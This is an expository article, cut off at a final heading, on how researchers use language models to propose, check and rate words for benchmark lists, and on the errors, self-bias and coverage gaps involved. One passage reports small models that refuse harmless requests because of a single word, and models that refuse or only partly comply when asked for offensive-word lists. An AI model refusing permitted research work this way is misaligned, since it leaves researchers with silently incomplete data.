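# Building Benchmark Word Lists with Large Language Models: Methods, Checks and Risks

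## What a benchmark word list is and what models do in building one

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare computer systems, in this case large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions and follow written instructions. Every model gets the same items and the same scoring rule, so a difference in scores should reflect a difference between the models. Some benchmarks depend on a word list, a set of words chosen beforehand. People long chose these words themselves, but researchers now give much of the work to language models, which suggest words, rate them and check one another's suggestions before a human expert reviews the result.

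*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) describes a Dutch benchmark with 200 test puzzles, each with three clues that point to a single word. The clues for "advocaat" describe a football coach (Dick Advocaat), a drink similar to eggnog, and the profession of lawyer. An answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key exactly, apart from capitals and stray spaces. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 59.2%, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. The best model with downloadable weights in the study scored 39.3%, and human scores ranged from 49.5% to 61.0%.

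### Three uses of a word list

The most direct use of a word list is as test items. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked small language models to define each of 429 rare English words in a sentence. They wanted to know how compressing a model to fit on a home computer affects its grasp of rare vocabulary. Before compression, one model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its most compressed version treated the word as a possible misspelling of "dire" but still produced fluent sentences containing "dirge". The words are rare by an outside measure, Zipf frequency, a logarithmic scale on which each step up means ten times as common. Their median is 2.34, or roughly one occurrence in every four or five million words of text.

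A word list may also favour rare words to make it less likely that a model simply remembers the answers. *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark of Modern Greek, has 500 words for models to inflect and favours uncommon ones for this reason. Only 8 of the 500 are high-frequency words. All 8 are verbs, mostly irregular ones such as "be" and "have" that are hard to leave out of a test of Greek inflection.

Word lists of this sort are among the oldest tests of language software. *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models* (Martínez, Conde and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to Landauer and Dumais, who used 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Their system inferred meaning from which words occur near one another and got 64% right, about the same as applicants to US colleges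 from non-English-speaking countries (65%). Scores rose gradually with later systems until one that its makers had tuned to the test reached 100%.

Another format mixes real words with invented ones such as "mensible" and asks whether each exists. The invented words expose test takers who say yes to everything. When Martínez and colleagues gave a Spanish test of this kind to seven models from 2023, one small model, Mistral-7B, accepted every invented word, while GPT-4 rejected 82.1% of them. Those scores are now dated, but the test also showed that an answer key can be wrong. Two of the 30 "invented" Spanish words, "vegada" and "capillo", were in some dictionaries, so the researchers dropped them. If both had stayed in, a model that correctly accepted them would have lost almost seven percentage points on the invented words. The test was first published for human test takers, so errors of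 this kind predate the use of models to write word lists.

A word list can also supply material for items. In the Dutch puzzles, the model never sees the word "advocaat", but the whole puzzle depends on it. In other benchmarks, the words go into test sentences. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and varies how common their words are. Every base model in the study gave lower probability to grammatical sentences with rarer words. A careless choice of vocabulary can therefore change how a model handles a sentence even when the grammar under test stays the same.

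The remaining use is counting. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how evenly a text collection mentions different groups, such as women and men. For this example, a program counts every occurrence of the words on two lists, one of words that refer to women and one of words that refer to men. The lists are used to measure the text, so no model has to answer anything about the words.

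### What one wrong word does

In a list of test items, every word usually carries the same weight, so one bad item among 429 can change a model's score by at most 0.23 percentage points. In a list of terms to count, a word's weight depends on how often it occurs, so a single mistake on a frequent word can decide the result.

Görge and colleagues summarise their counts with the Demographic Representation Score:

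$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_i}{\sum_{j} c_j}-\frac{1}{M}\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups and $c_i$ is the number of times words for group $i$ occur. With two groups, the score runs from 0 (equal mentions) to 0.5 (only one group appears). Suppose a collection of business news has 600 occurrences of words for women and 400 of words for men. Suppose also that someone has put "manager" on the male list, and the word occurs 500 times, for managers of either sex.

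| List | Female terms | Male terms | Female share | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 400 | 60% | 0.10 |
| With "manager" as a male term | 600 | 900 | 40% | 0.10 |

The score is unchanged, so a researcher could not detect the error from it, but anyone who looked at the counts would wrongly conclude that the collection neglects women. The error could also affect the data itself, because Görge and colleagues use such counts to decide which sentences to rewrite in favour of the less frequent group. With the faulty list, their method would add mentions of women to a collection that already favours them. A rare word in the wrong place, such as "manservant" on the female list with three occurrences, would do almost no harm.

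The best-known evidence that this happens in real research comes from before models were used to write the lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 lists of "seed" words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Most of their tests concern word embeddings, a technique that turns each word into a row of numbers (a vector) so that words from similar contexts are close together. To measure bias, a researcher checks how close the seed words for a group are to, for instance, a set of unpleasant words.

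Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who asks whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They compared reviews of romance novels with reviews of history and biography, using several published lists of female terms. One list starts with "woman, girl, she, mother" and another with "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians, socialite". With some lists, they found no significant difference between the genres, and with others they found a much larger one, so the scholar's answer would have depended on which list they used.

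Some of the faults they found are visible just from reading the words. A list for domestic work contained "mom", which makes any finding that links women to domestic work partly circular. A list for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", so the stereotype was already part of the measure. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and White Americans, both included "Harris" and "Robinson", and the method barely distinguished the lists (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1).

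A reader would miss other faults. One common method needs matched pairs such as man–woman and he–she. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled which words were paired, the clear male–female direction in the vectors disappeared. For words about social class, the shuffled pairs gave a direction that explained more of the variation than the intended pairs did.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), an independent reproduction that required new code, confirmed most of these results. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, likewise treated the choice of words as a source of measurement error, along with the scoring rule and the random starting point of training. The results on pairing don't apply to a plain count, but the faults of definition do, and they probably apply to any list, whether a person or a model wrote it.

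### How people made lists before, and what it cost

Antoniak and Mimno surveyed 18 papers, several of which used more than one method to choose words. Seven extracted words from a text collection, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from the social sciences and five picked words by hand. Only two used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Reusing a list takes almost no effort, which helps explain why faulty lists spread from paper to paper.

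Experts who pick words by hand can be precise, but they are slow and have their own blind spots. Text collections supply thousands of candidates (words proposed but not yet accepted), most of them useless. Van Noord and Voors started from 97,707 pages of the Dutch Wikipedia, which automatic filters reduced to 2,087 possible puzzles. One curator then read through these, discussing interesting cases with a second, and kept 222, rejecting almost nine in ten.

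The costs of crowdwork are easiest to see in word norms, which are average human ratings of words, such as how familiar a word is or the age at which people learn it. List makers use norms to decide which words are hard or well known enough, though norms are not themselves lists of test items.

In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) calculated that collecting ten ratings of one property for each of 40,000 words would cost at least $4,000, assuming five seconds per rating and the US federal minimum wage. The cost rises to about $5,400 if a quarter of the ratings are unusable. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, which cover eleven properties of about 40,000 words, required 32,456 completed surveys from 3,500 people. At $2.75 per survey, their pay came to about $89,000.

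Rating studies also take time. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, put large ones at 800 to 2,000 participants and 6 to 15 weeks of data collection. Trott's allowance for bad data looks too low. Green, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, rejected over half of the submissions they received because the answers hardly agreed with older norms.

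A language model can produce candidates or ratings in large quantities at a fraction of that cost, and researchers have used one to estimate the familiarity of more than 400,000 words and expressions. Researchers have also turned to models because of problems with existing sources. Singh and colleagues did so after lists from existing word databases proved too noisy. Görge and colleagues did so because the published lists were short, counted "nurse" as a female term, included animal pairs such as "cow" and "bull", and offered little for attributes other than gender.

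The age estimates that Green and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated at roughly .65 to .75 with human ones, high enough to be useful but well short of making the two interchangeable. In their practical guide, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) favour the method but advise using model ratings only to add to human data, and only after checking the procedure against human ratings. Researchers also still collect ratings from people. In August 2026, Grigoriev, Sugonyaev and colleagues published *Subjective age of acquisition norms for 30,849 Russian words*, based on ratings from 2,201 respondents.

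### The order of work and the roles of the models

A full project that uses models runs through eight steps:

1. Rules: the researchers write down which words qualify.
2. Proposals: one or more models suggest candidates.
3. Outside checks: the researchers look the candidates up in dictionaries and text collections.
4. Ranking: models or people rate the candidates, for example by difficulty.
5. Checks between models: other models accept or reject each candidate.
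6. Expert review: a person who knows the field decides.
7. Tests of the finished set: the researchers find out whether it measures what it should.
8. Release: they publish the set with a record of how they made it, or keep part of it private.

Few projects take every step. Görge and colleagues went from proposals and a frequency count to human validation, with no second model in between. Singh and colleagues checked their 429 candidates against dictionaries and word frequencies and then kept all of them.

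A proposer is a model that suggests candidates, and a checker is one that accepts, rejects or rates them. A builder is any model that helped to make the set, including one that wrote part of the answer key. A tested model is one that receives a score on the finished set. In the study by Singh and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the proposer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 expanded the answer key from one synonym per word to about seven, so it was also a builder. The tested models were 27 compressed versions of small open models. Two further models graded the definitions to measure how often the automatic scoring was wrong. The researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the main grader because OpenAI had made neither of these builders nor any of the tested models. Google's Gemma 4 was the secondary grader because Google had made the proposer and three of the tested models.

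If the same model proposes and checks the words, its approval adds very little, because it will probably repeat its own mistakes, such as wrongly classing "manager" as a male term. If a model that proposes words is also tested, the list will tend to consist of words it can produce, because the words it can't produce, and would have failed on, never become candidates. Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a set because it helped build that set. There may also be contamination, where a tested model is exposed to items or answers before the test.

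Writing the answer key may give a model another advantage, because scoring against a key favors particular wordings. Singh and colleagues examined the definitions that their scoring rejected from the eight smallest models before heavy compression. The main grader judged that 63.7% of these were correct but used words that were not in the key. A model that had written the key would presumably have fewer correct definitions rejected this way.

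How much this matters depends on which models are compared. Singh and colleagues mostly compare each compressed model with a less compressed version of itself, so any advantage Google's models get from a Google model proposing words should largely cancel out. It would not cancel out in a ranking of different companies' models on the same 429 words.

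## Writing the inclusion rules and asking models for candidate words

Most later steps remove words, so a word that the rules exclude or that no model proposes will rarely be added later. Görge and colleagues published their rules, a sample prompt and their finished lists, so a reader can follow individual words from the request to the final list. They needed lists for gender (female and male), age (young, middle-aged and old) and religion (Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism), mainly to count how often a text collection mentions each group.

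### Rules for what counts

The rules start from the idea of a category label, a word that people use to refer to a group or to one of its members. A word has to meet six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | The word refers to a relevant human group or a member of it | "cow" and "bull" for gender |
| Linguistically correct | The spelling and form are right | Misspellings |
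| Unambiguous | The word belongs to only one of the groups | "manager" for men |
| Free of association | The word is not a profession, trait or stereotype linked to the group | "nurse" for women, "peaceful" for Buddhists |
| Simple | The word is not a label joined to a neutral word | "male developer" |
| Not a proper name | The word is not a person's name | "Jordan", "Markus" |

Some of these rules respond to faults that Antoniak and Mimno had found in older lists, such as words that already contain a stereotype. The rule on compounds is there because a program that searches for both "male" and "male developer" would count the same mention twice.

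Görge and colleagues also recommend three criteria for the completeness of a list. It should include words' counterparts where these exist ("bride" and "groom"), give both singular and plural forms, and be long enough that adding words no longer changes the measurement. To test length, they started with the most frequent word for each group and added further words in descending order of frequency. For gender, the Demographic Representation Score changed by less than 0.00001 once the lists had reached 30 words.

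The score in that last test will settle even if some of the words are wrong, because the words enter in order of frequency and each one adds less to the count than the one before. The test also can't reveal a common word that nobody proposed. It doesn't apply to lists of test items, where a rare word counts as much as a common one. Görge and colleagues wanted longer lists anyway, because they also use the words to find sentences that may contain stereotypes.

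Even careful rules leave some decisions to the reviewer. The reviewer removed "manageress" as archaic, although none of the six criteria covers archaic words, and a second reviewer using the same criteria might well have kept it. The reviewer also removed "hafiz", a title for someone who has memorised the Quran, partly because it had no counterpart, although a counterpart was only recommended. Adding such decisions to the written rules as they come up would make the review easier to repeat.

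### From 4,500 requested words to 142 pairs

The procedure has four steps:

1. A model receives the rules along with good and bad examples, and generates words for each group in several independent runs. The researchers merge the runs and delete duplicates.
2. A program counts how often each word occurs in a text collection.
3. The program drops words that never occur.
4. The researchers take a fixed number of words from the top of each list, and a person checks them against the criteria. The "top" can mean the most frequent words or the ones the model produced first.

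Between the first two steps, extra prompts ask for missing counterparts and plurals.

Görge and colleagues asked two models for gender words, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. For each gender, they asked each model for 300 words in each of 15 runs, or 4,500 words in total. The reference list contained 222 gender pairs from 2018, of which 171 remained after a review against the six criteria.

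| Model | Group | Distinct words | Reference words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Female | 1,154 | 136 of 171 (80%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Male | 1,358 | 144 of 171 (84%) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Female | 589 | 90 of 171 (53%) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Male | 426 | 92 of 171 (54%) |

If every run delivered its 300 words, nearly three quarters of GPT-4.1's output and about nine tenths of Llama's were repeats. GPT-4.1 found more of the reference words at least partly because it produced two to three times as many different words. These figures don't show what share of either raw list was good.

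The 80% could also be slightly too high or too low. The reference list had been public for years, so GPT-4.1 may have seen it in training and partly reproduced it from memory. But the reviewed list still contains misspellings such as "mentleman" and "adultor", which a model that spells correctly would miss.

Görge and colleagues continued with GPT-4.1. For gender, they counted how often its candidate words appeared in a collection of about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from news, web pages and Wikipedia. They took the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words. Most pairs were in both selections, which left 324. A single reviewer from the research team then cut these to 142, rejecting 56%.

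After this, the list covered only about 56% of the reference list. GPT-4.1 had proposed 40 of the female reference words missing from the final list. But the final list includes 46 female and 47 male words that the reference list lacks, and these are more frequent in the collection than the reference words it leaves out. That was probably a good trade for counting mentions in this collection, but it would be a serious loss for a general inventory of English gender words.

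Ranking by frequency failed for religion. Common but vague words ranked highest, such as "community" for Christianity, while "protestant" came lower. A frequency count combines all of a word's meanings, so words with many uses rank higher. For religion and age, Görge and colleagues therefore took the first 100 words the model generated for each category. Gender may have been easier because some of its most common words, such as "he" and "she", are also among its clearest.

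Generation order also has a drawback. If the merged list places one run after another, its first 100 words will come almost entirely from the first run or two.

The review of these lists left 83 words for young people, 81 for old and 19 for middle-aged. For religion, it left 75 for Islam, 53 for Christianity, 38 for Judaism, 33 for Hinduism and 18 for Buddhism. The published examples of rejected words show the range of problems:

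| Rejected word | Proposed for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| manager | Male | Ambiguous |
| manageress | Female | Archaic |
| learner | Young | Association |
| parent | Middle-aged | Ambiguous |
| respected | Old | Association |
| monk | Buddhism | Ambiguous |
| European | Christianity | Association |
| chaturvedi | Hinduism | Name |
| hafiz | Islam | No counterpart, name |
| conservative | Judaism | Association |

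The review missed some words too. "Chaturvedi" is still in the published Hinduism list, along with two other surnames, "dwivedi" and "trivedi". The Judaism list includes "cohen" and "levi". The list for old people has "wrinkled", and the one for middle-aged people has "boomers", although the youngest baby boomers were about 60 when the paper came out. The list for young people contains "primaries", presumably meant as primary-school pupils. In American political news, the word nearly always refers to elections, so a collection with much campaign coverage would seem to mention young people far more often than it does.

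Görge and colleagues used only one reviewer, so they could not measure how often two people would have disagreed. They conclude that a model saves a good deal of human effort but that its unreviewed lists contain unsuitable words. The share of candidates the reviewer rejected supports this. The reviewer also missed some unsuitable words, which suggests that one reviewer isn't enough.

### Examples, runs and quotas

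The published prompt for religion gives the model six good examples for Buddhists: "buddhist", "monk", "nun", "sangha", "laywoman" and "layman". Only "buddhist" is on the finished list, and the reviewer explicitly rejected "monk". The prompt also gives "Laura" as an example of a category label, although one of its rules forbids names. That contradiction may have contributed to the surnames, though nobody tested this. Checking the examples against the inclusion rules before the first request would have caught both problems.

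The bad examples are all insults or stereotypes, such as "greedy" and "exotic". Judging by the table above, the model needed more guidance on names and on words that fit several groups. A team could run a small trial first, review the output, and use the model's actual mistakes as bad examples in the main request.

Repeated runs help because a model's answers vary from run to run. The most detailed recent figures come from *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026), which put 50 shopping questions, such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?", to six systems 15 times each. A single run found 62% to 77% of the organisations that five runs would find, and ten runs found 93% to 95% of what all 15 found. Żatuchin is affiliated with a firm called Rankfor.AI, and the study counted brands and companies, so the exact percentages may not hold for words.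 Words probably follow the same general pattern, with large gains at first and small ones after about ten runs.

Cleaning the data too early can make a search look more complete than it is. Żatuchin found that an automatic filter had discarded one-word names that occurred only once. After he restored the relevant ones, the share of names that ten runs of Mistral Large recovered fell from 94% to 90%. When building a word list, words proposed only once are often mistakes, but they may be the rare words the researcher wants, so it is safer to keep them until someone has checked them.

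The Good–Turing estimate offers a simple way to decide when to stop asking for more words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this method, which estimates the chance that the next draw will be new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of draws. Suppose 15 runs of 300 words contain 90 words that came up only once. The estimated chance that the next word is new is then 90/4,500, or 2%, so another run of 300 should bring about six new words. Whether that is worth another run depends on how many of the six are likely to be valid.

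Spelling variants distort this figure. Görge and colleagues' finished gender list includes both "fiance" and "fiancé", and if each variant had come up once, the formula would count them as two discoveries. More importantly, a figure close to zero only means that this model would produce few new words in response to this prompt. Another model, or the same model with another prompt, might still produce many.

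Asking for each category separately is one way to vary the prompt. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) did this with GPT-3, a model from 2020, to find dogwhistles. These are coded expressions that sound harmless to most people but carry a hostile message to some. Its 51 requests produced 154 candidates. Of the requests, 17 were general, 25 named a target group and 9 named the kind of person who uses such terms. Terms that came up often in response to general requests were the most likely to be in the researchers' glossary, and terms from requests about anti-Muslim or anti-transgender dogwhistles were the least likely. The glossary may explain part of that gap, since it lacked some plausible terms.

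Equal quotas have a related problem, because some categories have fewer suitable words than others. Görge and colleagues reviewed up to 100 words for each age group and kept only 19 for middle age. English has few words that refer only to middle-aged people, so a model that has to produce hundreds will fill the list with words such as "parent". A quota helps ensure that no category is overlooked, but it works better for deciding how many words to request than how many to keep.

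### Whether several models bring more variety

Using several models may turn up words that one of them misses. In Żatuchin's study, six systems together named a median of 38.5 organisations per question, and the best single system covered 83% of them. Fifteen of the 38.5 came from only one system. The extra models therefore added names, though the count doesn't show how many were relevant.

Other evidence suggests that the gain is smaller than one would expect from the number of models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to language models and to 102 people. Two of the tests produce word lists. In one, participants name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. In the other, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. The researchers turned each list into a vector and measured the distance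 between lists, where 0 means that two lists have practically the same meaning.

| Test | Mean distance between seven models | Mean distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated nouns | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Chain of up to 20 words | 0.53 | 0.84 |

The seven models came from seven different makers, but their lists shared many more words than the human lists did. This similarity shows only when someone compares lists from different models. On the test with unrelated nouns, the average model list was more varied than the average human one.

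Wenger and Kenett also tried to increase variety by changing the instructions on a third test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The strongest instructions told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. The mean distance between different models' answers rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between different people's answers. In a smaller comparison, five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another almost as much as models from different companies. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

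In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with longer answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. For the request "Write a metaphor about time", the answers of 25 models seemed to form two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. The researchers warn that combining models may not bring real variety if their training was similar.

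Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them overstated. Two answers to the same request are similar simply because they share a topic, and even pairs that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained after this correction, since pairs in the original study were two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. There was also no human comparison, and people writing about time may use the river metaphor as often as models do.

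In their own count of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. A sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver each appeared in 14% to 18% of the answers, and every other image in 6% or fewer. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Asking a model for hundreds of words in one reply, as Görge and colleagues did, is therefore probably better than asking many times for one or a few words. Rewording the prompt reduced the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no clear increase in the number of different ideas.

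There are countless good metaphors for time, but only a limited number of English words refer exclusively to women. If two models both propose "mother" and "waitress", they agree because the words are right. For a word list, the important question is whether the models also leave out the same words.

Comparing models' word associations with people's gives some idea of how much a model can leave out. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small and now outdated models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on nearly 12,000 cue words from a large human study. Each model responded to every cue 100 times, each time giving the first three words it associated with the cue. The researchers then kept only words in WordNet, a large lexical database, and dropped associations that came up only once.

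| Source | Different responses before filtering | Human words missing after filtering | Model's words absent from human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 105,367 | 16% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 41,369 | 32% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15,275 | 41% | 8% |

Each source gave more than three million responses, so Haiku repeated itself very often. People had also used nearly all of Haiku's words, but it missed 41% of the human vocabulary. Llama missed far less and added many words that no group of people had produced often enough to count. Some of these may be reasonable associations and others may be noise, because Abramski and colleagues did not remove every nonsensical response.

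For a word list, the choice between two such models depends on how the candidates will be checked. With good automatic checks, a model like Llama would be the better choice, since a later step can remove bad words but can't restore missing ones. If a single expert has to read every candidate, a shorter and cleaner list might be better, even with some words missing. Free association is a looser task than listing words that fit a rule, so the percentages probably don't transfer. But they show that models can differ a lot in how much they cover, so a short trial of several models is worthwhile before choosing one.

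### Words that models are trained to withhold

Some benchmarks need offensive words, for example to test whether a filter recognises hate speech. Developers train models to avoid producing such language, which affects which models can propose candidate words. In 2025, Abdelzaher and Tóth directly asked OpenAI models for lists of offensive words (*You get it through lexicography*). The two newer models refused, while the older GPT-3.5 often complied.

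Partial refusals are harder to handle than outright ones, which at least make it clear that something is missing. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model had to paraphrase sentences with words of varying offensiveness, and it occasionally refused when the language was extremely offensive. A word list with similar gaps would contain mostly milder words, and a hate-speech filter tested on it could look better or worse than it really is, depending on which words the filter handles well.

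Refusals can also affect lists unrelated to hate speech. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied small open models that decline harmless requests because of a single word, and found that slurs and sexual terms were among the words most likely to cause this. A vocabulary list for medicine or slang could lose entries this way. Logging refused and empty answers by category would help prevent missing entries from being mistaken for words the language lacks.

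Researchers can also get offensive words from other sources. *Explain the Flag* (2026) uses words from the English, French and Greek editions of Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, partly because there were few large open alternatives, especially for Greek. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection tasks* (2023) uses terms from 13 people hired in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya, which others from the same country then checked. Both methods take more work than prompting a model, but the dictionary provides a source for every word, and local people may know recent or regional terms that a model would miss even if it answered the prompt.

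### Estimating how many words are missing

Comparing a model's words with a reference list shows how many known words the model missed, but many subjects have no such list. Görge and colleagues could not make the comparison for age or religion because no extensive list covered the same groups. The overlap between two separately made lists can instead give a rough estimate of how many words are missing. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are already marked. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the same family of methods to incomplete records of what AI systems did.

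Suppose that one list has 200 valid words, a second has 150, and 100 words are on both. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. Two thirds of the second list (100 of 150) is also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all suitable words, then the first list should contain about two thirds of those as well. Since it has 200 words, there should be about 300 in total:

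$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{100} = 300$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of words they share. Together the two lists have 250 different words, so they would seem to cover about 83% of all suitable words.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a word no more likely to be on the other. Lists from two language models usually violate this assumption, because both models tend to produce the common words and miss the same rare ones. Suppose that 600 suitable words exist. The first list contains a third of them, so an independent second list of 150 would share about 50 words with it. If the models' similarity raises the overlap to 100, the formula gives 300, half the true number. In general, if two lists share $d$ times as many words as independent lists would, the estimate will be too low by a factor of $d$.

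The next table keeps the lists at 200 and 150 words and the true total at 600, and changes only the overlap.

| Shared words | Different words found | Estimated total | Estimated coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 600 | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 275 | 400 | 69% | 46% |
| 100 | 250 | 300 | 83% | 42% |
| 125 | 225 | 240 | 94% | 38% |

As the lists become more alike, the researcher finds fewer words, but the estimated coverage goes up. In the extreme case, two runs of the same model may overlap almost completely, and the formula will then give an estimate of almost no missing words.

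The estimate will instead be far too high if a researcher shows the second model the first list and asks for additions, because this reduces the overlap. Invalid words and inconsistent spelling also inflate the estimate, because they make the lists longer without adding to the overlap. The formula therefore needs checked lists that follow the same spelling rules.

The published gender lists give a rough estimate of how many female terms there are in total. The reviewed list from GPT-4.1 has 142 female entries, the reference list has 171, and 96 of the reference entries are also on the model's list. The estimate is therefore 142 × 171 / 96, or about 253, compared with 217 on the two lists together. It is rough partly because both lists repeat some words, such as "lady". The true number is probably higher, since both lists lean towards familiar words and GPT-4.1 may have learned from the reference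 list.

For the estimate, it is better to take the second list from a dictionary, a text collection or people who haven't seen the first list than from a second model. Common words will still turn up in both lists, so it is safer to read the result as a minimum.

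## Checking candidates against dictionaries and text collections

A language model may propose a word that doesn't exist, or describe a word as rare when people use it every day. Dictionaries and word counts from large text collections catch many of these mistakes with little effort. These checks mattered a great deal in the study by Singh and colleagues, who kept every word that Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed. They had earlier rejected lists from WordNet and from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, as too noisy. Before testing any model, they fixed their list of 429 nouns, verbs and adjectives, including "pusillanimous", "gasconade" and "recondite", so they could not drop words that gave inconvenient results.

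### Whether the words exist

Singh and colleagues looked up all 429 words in three sources: WordNet, the lexical database mentioned earlier; web2, a public-domain word list from a 1934 Webster's dictionary; and wordfreq, a free program that gives a word's Zipf frequency.

| Source | Words found | Words missing |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 425 | 4 |
| web2 | 420 | 9 |
| wordfreq (frequency above zero) | 423 | 6 |

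Six words had a frequency of zero, which the program returns both for made-up strings and for real words too rare for its list. All six had entries in both WordNet and web2, so they were real. Each of the 429 words appeared in at least one of the three sources.

A stricter rule requiring every word to appear in all three sources would have removed between 15 and 19 words, about 4% of the list, probably all of them genuine vocabulary. The six zero-frequency words are in both dictionaries, so they can't be among the words missing from WordNet or web2. The exact total depends on how many of WordNet's four missing words are also missing from web2.

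Accepting a word because it appears in one source has the opposite weakness. Up to four of the 429 words may be in wordfreq but in neither dictionary, and a frequency in wordfreq is poor evidence that a word exists, because common misspellings have frequencies too. The evidence is even weaker for compounds. Speer warns in *wordfreq* that the program estimates a compound's frequency from its parts, so the invented "owl-flavored" gets a Zipf frequency of 3.3, which would make it more common than at least three quarters of Singh and colleagues' words. It seems best to have a person review every word that fails any check, which in this study would have meant fewer than 20 words.

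Dictionaries also have gaps. Two scientists coined "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in 1964, so a dictionary from 1934 can't contain it. Slang, regional words and new technical terms are especially likely to be missing, and a benchmark may need those words. In tests that need invented words, a gap can let a real word pass as invented, as with the two Spanish items that Martínez and colleagues had to drop.

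A word can be in the dictionary and still have meanings that a test item doesn't account for. One pair in *FreqBLiMP* contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with the supposedly ungrammatical "Splicers weren't flounced". The second sentence is marked wrong because "flounce", in the sense of moving in an exaggerated way, takes no object. But "flounce" can also mean to trim a garment with a strip of gathered cloth, and in that sense it does take an object. If a model accepts the sentence, its choice may reflect this second meaning rather than a grammatical error.

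### How rare the words are

For English, Speer drew on seven kinds of text: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, Speer discarded the sources with the highest and lowest frequency and averaged the rest, so a single unusual source can't make a word look common. By this measure, Singh and colleagues' 429 words have a median of 2.34, and the middle half lie between 1.96 and 2.68. The highest value is 3.81, which is below the 4 that Singh and colleagues treat as the start of everyday vocabulary.

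Each spelling of a word has its own frequency, which makes strict cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. In English, a rule that excludes words with a Zipf frequency of 4 or higher would reject "cafe" (4.09) but accept "café" (3.75).

The program also has a lower limit. Its long English list stops at a Zipf frequency of 1, or one occurrence per 100 million words. The program returns zero for any word not on the list, so averaging zeros as if they were measurements gives too low a figure. For some languages, including Greek and Hungarian, the program has only a short list that stops at 3, or one occurrence per million words. More than three quarters of Singh and colleagues' English words are rarer than that, so the program would return zero for most words on a comparable Greek list.

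The study's results suggest that these frequencies partly reflect what models know. Singh and colleagues asked each model to use each word in three sentences and define it in one. They repeated the tasks with compressed versions of the models, which stored each parameter (an internal number set by training) in as few as about 2.6 bits instead of the usual 16. Three of the most compressed versions stopped working. In models with fewer than two billion parameters, correct definitions fell by 20% to 67%, usually far more than the ability to include the word in a sentence. Most models with about three billion parameters or more lost less than 15% of their correct definitions.

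Losses were also greater among rarer words. One small model, LFM2-1.2B, lost 51% of the definitions it previously got right in the rarest third of the list, compared with 21% in the most common third. Of the seven small models that had a version at the heaviest compression, six were significantly more likely to lose the definitions of rarer words.

Singh and colleagues separately tested 100 common words, with a median Zipf frequency of 4.97, for comparison. After compression, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its rare-word definitions and 12% of its common-word definitions. If this happened only because defining words is harder than using them, the losses should have been about equal.

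### Machine-written text in the counts

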